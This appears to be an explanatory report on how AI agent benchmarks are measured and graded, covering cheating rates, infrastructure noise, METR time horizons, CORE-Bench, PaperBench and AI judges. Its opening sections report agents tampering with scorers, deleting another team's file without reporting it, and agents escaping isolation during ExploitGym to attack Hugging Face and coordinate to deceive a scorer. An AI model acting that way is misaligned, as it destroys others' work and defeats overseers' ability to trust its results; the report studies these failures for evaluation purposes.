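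AISI used an AI model to search the transcripts and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, since the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its own search tool found. Such review removes false alarms but can't recover cases the tool missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably tell when an agent uses one. The resulting count gives no information about loopholes that nobody knows of.

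The broadest comparison of models comes from the security startup Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
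| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheated if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A grader that measured only free space would have passed this run.

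The definition therefore covers more than fooling a grader, and the rates don't measure how much any other benchmark's scores are inflated. The rates are also quite uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon is less secure than its lead over Grok 4.7. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

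Cheating can also extend beyond the simulation. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a security benchmark called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Around 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Computing limits and failing tools

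The score also depends on the computer that runs the simulation, even when the grader is sound and the agent is honest. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power. Terminal-Bench lists recommended resources for each task, and under the strictest setting the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded them.

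| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the memory allowance prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents in those runs would have failed anyway. Above triple the allowance, the success rate rose faster than the crashes declined. The extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing very large software packages.

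In one statistics task, some models start by installing the usual data-science packages and, under strict limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others succeed by implementing the mathematics themselves with basic tools. Tight limits favour models that use few resources, while generous limits favour models that use heavy tools well. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but a score reported without the limits conflates them. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

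Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. Until they do, it advises scepticism about score differences of less than 3 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points, less than the 6 points that one model gained from extra resources alone on the previous version. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, the gap between the same two models is 12.7 points.

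Scores also vary by chance, even on identical machines. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of three models on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Infrastructure problems can also prevent part of a test from running. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for this reason. A score of 70% on 477 problems could correspond to a score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500.

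Agents seem to handle tool failures better than changes to the prompt, at least in customer service. Princeton HAL rates agents' robustness to faults on the cleaned airline tasks, on a scale up to 1, and 12 of the 13 highest-ranked agents score at least 0.95. Ten of the 13 score lower on robustness to prompt changes, and none scores higher.

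## Tasks that take people hours or weeks: METR's time horizons

A pass rate describes only the tasks in one benchmark. It can't show how far a model that solves 40% of hard software problems is ahead of one that solves 90% of easy ones, and it stops being informative once the best models approach 100%. METR instead uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which also scored tasks for messiness, introduced this measure. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no maximum, so it can keep growing as models improve. But METR can measure that growth only if it has tasks that the best models fail and knows how long those tasks take people.

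### Timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66 so that it could also measure models as weak as GPT-2. Each of these is a single step that takes a software developer less than a minute.

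| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert one data format to another, and write a script that does it |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

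To time the longer tasks, METR contracted professionals with an average of about five years' experience. These baseliners got the same instructions and tools as the agents, but no AI help. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other baseliners. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

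RE-Bench tasks have no fixed endpoint, because the goal is to get the best result possible. METR sets their length at eight hours and counts a model's run as a success if its score matches the average for people who worked seven to nine hours.

METR had no valid successful baseline for 21 HCAST tasks. Someone had completed each task at least once, often a METR employee checking that it worked, but not under the proper conditions. METR estimated the lengths of these tasks from such checks and from the times for similar tasks.

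### From success rates to a horizon

METR runs each model several times on every task and records each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, to success against the logarithm of human time:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the probability of success is 1/2 for any β. The fit gives the h and β that best match the recorded runs.

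Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each of five lengths.

| Human time | Successes in 10 attempts | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 68% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 19% |

The best fit has h = 1 hour and β = 1.06. On this curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that are about 16 minutes long, which is its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found very similar results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

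h and β determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not measured separately. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains that a model that improves on hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon. If the model in the example had succeeded in four of its four-hour attempts instead of two, its 50% horizon would rise to about an hour and a quarter. But the curve would also be flatter, so the 80% horizon would fall from 16 minutes to 12, even though the model did no worse on any task.

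A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

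Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models against their release dates and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They were more confident in this rate than in any one model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, and if a suite happens to contain easier ones, every model's horizon will be too long.

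### A longer suite, and a faster trend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, graders had errors or a model could easily exploit a flaw. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The extra tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The confidence interval around that number ran from under two hours to 21 hours with the original suite, and from just under three hours to about 12 with the new one.

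| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models in the table had not changed, but the older ones now looked weaker and the newer ones stronger. The doubling time for models since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but that comparison reuses the old estimates for the earliest models.

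Only five of the 31 long tasks had human baselines, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates of how long a person would take. These long tasks were the ones that mattered most for measuring new models.

### When the tasks run out

Estimating a horizon well requires a suite with tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts at four-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. The formula then gives an h of 36 hours if β is 1 but 12 hours if β is 2, and a suite on which the model rarely fails gives little information about β.

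Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came close to this situation. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours.

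Small statistical choices also matter more when so few failures constrain the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR's time-horizon chart "might be obsolete soon". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

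The following month, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release. According to *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026), METR ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to what it could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit. The model still occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

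METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone could not support that conclusion, so METR also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. This means the evaluator had to depend partly on the developer to answer a question that matters for safety.

### The tasks of November 2026

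METR's November update added harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. (The update also has tasks that depend on judgment, where models did less well.)

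Going from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This roughly matches the reported rate, given that the two horizons come from different task suites.

In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's new result of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast. This may not settle which forecast was better, because the new tasks could be harder for models than old tasks of the same length.

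The lengths of very long tasks are hard to establish. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Where METR has no reliable human time, it generally uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. But someone who has just designed a task knows where the difficulties are and may forget how long a newcomer would need to find them.

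Kwa and colleagues found evidence that such errors can distort a trend. They calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified using its reviewers' estimates of how long each repair would take. The doubling time for recent models came out at about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. When contractors did some of the repairs, their times showed that the reviewers had underestimated the easiest ones the most. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so their horizons came out too short, which made progress to the strong models look faster than it was.

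### The price of a human baseline

Replacing estimates with measurements would be expensive. If two people attempted each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, they would work 3,200 hours, more than the 2,529 hours behind all of the baselines in the original study. At $150 an hour, that would cost $480,000. About half of the original attempts at longer tasks failed, and at that rate, getting two successful completion times per task could take close to twice as many hours. METR would also have to find professionals who can spare four full working days for a single task, and find new ones each time models become too capable for the existing tasks.

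Many of those professionals no longer want to work without AI. METR encountered this in a different experiment, on how AI tools affect developers' speed, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier round, experienced open-source developers were about 20% slower with AI tools. In the next round, which began in August 2025, significantly more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably affected who volunteered.

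The developers who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse to work without it, so results from those who remain will tend to understate how much it helps. The direction of the bias is less clear for baselines. People who still prefer to work unaided may be unusually skilled, which would make tasks look short, or they may have fewer other offers. Some who agree may use AI secretly. METR's reviewers discarded baselines in which people had used disallowed tools, but there is more to check in a week of work than in an hour.

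One proposal is to measure cost instead of time. A task's difficulty would be the lowest price of getting it done to the required standard, using any combination of people and AI tools. People could keep using their usual tools, and a job that needs five specialists for a day would have as clear a price as one that takes one person a week. But prices change. If better models cut the cost of a task from $5,000 to $500, the task would look ten times easier even though it hadn't changed, so evaluators would need to fix prices at a particular date. The measure would also no longer involve human ability for tasks that AI can do alone.

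Another suggestion, which Cotra credits to a METR colleague, is to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need. Several people can hardly split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. But a team can easily divide a month-long project, and a company might finish it in a week. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. METR already excludes the clearest cases, and would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many real projects can be only partly divided, and their length in one person's working time may overstate how hard they are.

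### Whose hours, and what kind of work

People often share METR's chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR rejects this reading on its website, stating that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Most published criticism concerns how much the measured hours differ from hours of ordinary work.

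Some of this criticism is about the baseliners, who are paid by the hour and so gain little from hurrying. If they work slowly, every task looks longer and every model looks more capable. METR partly addresses this by paying bonuses for speed. It also points to the baseliners' experience and says that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR nevertheless accepts that its times are probably too long, because the baseliners know much less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

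When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratio applied to the new suite, a horizon of 27 hours would correspond to between 1.5 and 5.5 hours of a maintainer's work. The ratio is probably smaller for most of METR's tasks, which are self-contained so that a newcomer can do them. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

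Other critics object that the tasks are unlike real work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic graders. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, the longer tasks in the original suite averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

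METR replies that progress was about as fast on the messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from early 2023 in both the messier and cleaner groups. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly. These results are reasonable evidence about the rate of progress, but they don't cover tasks messier than any in the suite. The measured horizon also depends on the grader, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's was far shorter when maintainers judged its code.

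Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that real work is far messier and that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, which are estimates based on models' scores on other benchmarks. Much of the gap may also come from whose working time is counted, because employees know their own projects, and METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as such people. Even an 18-fold difference would leave a gap, and it would be a reason not to read METR's hours as hours of an employee's work. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October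 2026 than the forecasts predict, which a difference in whose time is counted would not explain.

### The level of a horizon and its doubling time

If every task in the suite took people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon would be half as long too. The doubling time would stay the same, because all the horizons would shrink by the same proportion. The length of a horizon can therefore be much more or less uncertain than its growth rate, and a recent reanalysis measured both.

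METR's calculation treats each task's length as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in these lengths, since few people had done each task, some attempts had failed, and METR had only an estimate for some tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The horizons themselves moved much more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only the successful times. A task that one person finished in three hours and another abandoned after ten counts as a three-hour task, even though it would typically take longer. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which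 would turn Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours into about 5 or 28 hours.

An error that grows with the length of the task would also affect the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people did the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, and has asked METR for the necessary data. If they did, long tasks would look shorter than they would be for an average baseliner, and actual progress would be faster than the chart shows. Overestimating the length of long tasks would make progress look faster than it is. Suppose horizons appear to rise from one hour to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling every four months. If the tasks that METR rates at 16 hours really take eight, there were only three doublings, and the doubling time is more than five months. Only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have human times, so nobody can rule out an error of this size.

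Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from which questions each student answered correctly. They treated 26 AI models as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions. They then fitted one flexible curve for all the models, relating each task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes people. METR had tried flexible curves before without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model.

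Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. On tasks the researchers had held back, the new curve predicted success better than METR's method by all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

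A model got the same result in every run on 83% of tasks, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Running a model eight times on one task therefore adds much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to how models compare with each other than to how many minutes of human work each can do.

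The reanalysis does not challenge the exponential growth itself. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) had argued that this growth follows almost automatically from the logistic curve, since each additional task a new model solves extends the trend. This is partly right, because if a suite's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a steady rise in the number solved appears as exponential growth in hours. But the curve contains no information about release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. If new models had stopped solving more tasks, the same method would have produced a flat line.

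Extrapolating the trend is much riskier. Kwa and colleagues' original trend implied a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length around September 2027. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. The relation between human time and difficulty could also change again for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's data stopped at about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models.

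## Reproducing research papers: rubrics and AI judges

Repeating a published study can take days, but the results are already known, which should make an attempt easier to grade. How much easier depends on how much of the study the agent has to repeat. If the agent runs the original researchers' code, it only has to report the right results, which a program can check against an answer key. If it has to rebuild the experiments from the paper alone, it may get only some parts right, and someone has to decide how much credit those parts deserve.

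### Comparing results with a key

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on running existing code from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent gets a paper's code and data and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a trained model was. It passes only if it answers every question about the paper correctly.

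The CORE-Bench team needed a benchmark that was much easier to build than to solve, but a researcher can take hours to find out whether an ordinary paper's code works. The team therefore chose papers from CodeOcean, a website that stores research code with a working software setup, and withheld the setup from agents at the hardest level. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises this choice because it favours projects that are already reproducible. Published code often fails to run or gives results that differ from the paper's, and CORE-Bench does not test whether an agent would notice these problems.

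The team made the answer key by running each paper's code three times. The grader accepts any number within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. If the three runs give 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, the interval extends from about 0.87 to 0.97. But if all three give 0.9231, the interval has no width and the grader accepts only 0.9231. Answers varied between runs on only 17 of the 181 questions, so most numerical answers presumably had no margin. The lack of margin caused little trouble in 2024, when the best agent passed 21% of the hardest tasks.

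### Correct answers marked wrong

In late 2025 the team tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and the model scored 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and it scored 78%. Carlini also told the team that some of the remaining failures looked like grading errors. The team checked the answers by hand, regraded eight tasks as correct, and removed one that needed a dataset no longer online. It announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now lists the Claude Code run at 77.78% from the automatic grader and 95.5% after the manual review.

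Some rejected answers differed from the key only by a tiny rounding error, which a zero-width interval does not allow. Others came from a reasonable reading of an ambiguous question. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose output gives the same accuracy twice, unrounded in a text file and rounded in a figure. The agent reported the unrounded value, but the key had the rounded one. Another task asks for the colour of the line with the highest peak, but the output contains two plots that fit the question, and they use different colours.

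Earlier agents had rarely exposed these faults because they usually got stuck installing software and never reached an answer. One faulty task went undetected in the three manual runs because they all gave the same result. After several agents failed it for no apparent reason, the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied.

The 2025 manual review looked for correct answers among the failures. Nadgir and colleagues also examined the passes, using a language model to search the agents' transcripts for suspicious steps. In 20 of the 45 tasks, an agent could get the right answer without reproducing anything, usually from a file already in the project. One question asks for the label of a blue line in a plot, but the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order, so an agent could work out the label without drawing the plot. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks had an error, a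 shortcut or both.

The team corrected or replaced these tasks, and the best agents still scored between 97% and 100% on the new version's 39 tasks, so their high scores were mostly real. Some other agents' low scores may be a poor measure of their models' abilities, since GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with the team's scaffold and 94.9% with OpenAI's coding tool.

### A tree of weighted criteria

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives agents the larger task of rebuilding a paper's experiments from scratch. It uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and can search the web but must not use the authors' code. It submits its own code with a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators run this script on a fresh computer, which lets them distinguish real output from numbers the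 agent wrote into a file beforehand.

A correct replication could take many forms, and a partial one deserves some credit, so the team grades each submission against a tree-shaped rubric. The top requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. The next level lists those contributions individually, and each level below is more specific. The division stops when an expert who knows the paper could check a requirement in under 15 minutes. These final criteria are either met or not met. They total 8,316, with between 69 and 1,963 per paper. Some concern whether the code is correct, some whether a particular experiment ran, and some whether its result matches the paper.

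Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's original authors corrected it. This took several weeks per paper. The rubric writers also weighted every requirement by its importance relative to the others under the same heading. Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics would be just as valid, and different weights would give the same submission a different score.

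Each part's score is the weighted average of the scores of the criteria under it. The parts are then averaged in the same way, up to the top of the tree. The invented example below has three levels, with weights in brackets.

| Part of the paper | Criterion | Verdict | Score of the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method (2) | Training code is correct (3) | Met | 75% |
| | Data preparation is correct (1) | Not met | |
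| Main experiment (3) | Code is correct (1) | Met | 50% |
| | Experiment ran (1) | Met | |
| | Accuracy matches the paper (2) | Not met | |
| Comparison with an older method (1) | Experiment ran (1) | Not met | 0% |
| | Difference matches the paper (1) | Not met | |

The overall score is (2 × 75% + 3 × 50% + 1 × 0%)/6, or 50%, even though the submission has reproduced no results. To find how much a criterion counts toward the total, multiply its shares of the weight at each level. The accuracy of the main experiment counts for 3/6 × 2/4, or 25% of the total, and data preparation for 2/6 × 1/4, or about 8%. A grading error on accuracy therefore changes the total three times as much as an equal error on data preparation.

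The best agent in the main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on the criteria about code, 1.8% on those about running experiments and 0.7% on those about results. For a human baseline, the team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. They made three attempts at each of four papers, working part-time for up to four weeks, and could use AI assistants. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. The model led at first but made most of its progress in the first hour, and the human participants overtook it after about a day of work.

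The comparison favours the humans because it sets the best of three human attempts against the average of o1's runs. Even the best human attempts got only 8.9% on the criteria about results, so a score near 100% would be far above these experts' level. Today's models are much stronger than o1. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored higher than any of the company's previous models, but the test used only ten of the 20 papers, so the result is not directly comparable with the earlier scores.

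### Testing the judge against people

Experts took tens of hours to grade one submission by hand, so the PaperBench team built an AI judge that runs on OpenAI's o3-mini. It grades each criterion separately, using the paper, some neighbouring criteria and the relevant files from the submission. If the submission is too long to include in full, the judge first ranks the files by relevance and uses only the top ones. The judge costs about $66 per submission, compared with $1,200 for an expert who works 12 hours at $100 an hour.

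To test the judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade partial replications of five papers on every criterion. They compared the judge's verdicts with the human grades using F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls when the judge accepts criteria that people rejected, or vice versa. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts and 0.84 for the much more expensive o1.

The judge was best on criteria about results, with an F1 of 0.94, and worst on those about code, with 0.72. It can check a result by comparing a number in the output with one in the paper, but it has to predict from reading the code whether it does what the paper describes. The team considers 0.72 acceptable. But agents earned nearly all of their points on the code criteria, so their scores depended mainly on the verdicts the judge was most likely to get wrong. The test also used only five papers and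 didn't include submissions designed to fool the judge, which the team left to later work.

### When grading errors average out

A score that adds up hundreds of small verdicts can be accurate even if many of them are wrong. Suppose a submission meets all 50 equally weighted criteria in a rubric, and the judge gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 verdicts are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If a submission must meet every criterion to pass, this judge will fail perfect work about 64% of the time. If the score is instead the percentage of criteria met, the judge makes one mistake per submission on average, which lowers the score by only 2 points.

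A single error may also affect several criteria. Suppose the 50 criteria fall into five groups of ten, each group depends on a different file, and the judge has a 2% chance of misreading each file. When it misreads one, it grades all ten criteria in that group incorrectly.

| | Independent errors | Errors shared by groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts per submission, on average | 1 | 1 |
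| Chance that all 50 verdicts are right | 36% | 90% |
| Average score of perfect work | 98% | 98% |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2 points | 6 points |

When grading mistakes are concentrated in fewer submissions instead of spread evenly, all-or-nothing verdicts become much more reliable, but averages become less reliable.

With a lower pass mark, the judge's errors cause trouble only for submissions near the mark. If the mark is 80%, the judge with independent errors will almost never fail perfect work, but it will fail about half of the submissions that meet exactly 40 of the 50 criteria. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow written procedures, shows the effect in practice. Its judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions. On one strict measure, which marks each of 50 tasks as a pass or a fail, people passed 20% of the tasks, while the judge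 passed 26% in one run and 20% in a second.

Averaging over many criteria reduces random variation in a score but not bias. Suppose a judge is wrong about 17% of criteria, whether or not the submission meets them, and a rubric has 400 independent criteria of equal weight. A submission that meets 30% of them will score about 0.30 × 0.83 + 0.70 × 0.17, or 37%. The random variation is only about 2 points, and a longer rubric would reduce it further, but the extra 7 points would remain. Grading errors inflate low rubric scores as they do low pass rates.

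PaperBench's judge was 83% accurate overall on five papers, but its errors can't have been spread evenly across submissions. It gave the weakest agents about 5% on the code criteria, which would be impossible if it accepted 17% of unmet criteria in every submission. Those agents often stopped early, so there was presumably little work for the judge to misjudge. The 83% figure is therefore an uncertain guide to how accurately it grades stronger agents, which submit more code that looks right.

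### Physicians and AI graders on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench uses rubrics to grade medical advice. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, 262 of whom worked on the benchmark. The original grader is GPT-4.1. OpenAI also released 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians each judged whether a reply met a criterion. Researchers can use these cases to check whether an AI grader agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other.

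*MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, tested Google's Gemma-4-31B this way using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against one another. *PRBench* (2025) found a similar result for professional reasoning tasks. Its two best judges had a kappa of about 0.60 with experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts.

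Scoring slightly above the physicians does not make Gemma a better judge of medicine. A grader that reliably predicts the majority opinion will beat the individual physicians on this measure, even if it adds no medical insight and the majority is wrong. Suppose three physicians split two to one on a criterion. A grader that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three, or 67%, while only one of the three possible pairs of physicians agrees, or 33%.

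Two graders can also pass this kind of test and still give very different scores. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 6.9 points higher on HealthBench, and 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The paper attributes the difference to Gemma's leniency on criteria that apply to one particular conversation. The comparison with physicians could not have revealed this leniency, because the physicians' judgements cover only the consensus criteria, which are a different group. Subtracting a constant would not correct the difference, because its size depends on the type of criterion.

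### Known biases of model judges

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews several judge biases that have little to do with the quality of the work. A judge that compares two answers may be influenced by which comes first, and judges tend to favour their own text or text that resembles it. A judge can also give very consistent verdicts that agree poorly with people's. Evaluators can look for some of these faults by changing an answer in ways that shouldn't matter. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a free software library, generates reworded, reformatted and longer versions of answers and checks whether the judge's verdict stays the same.

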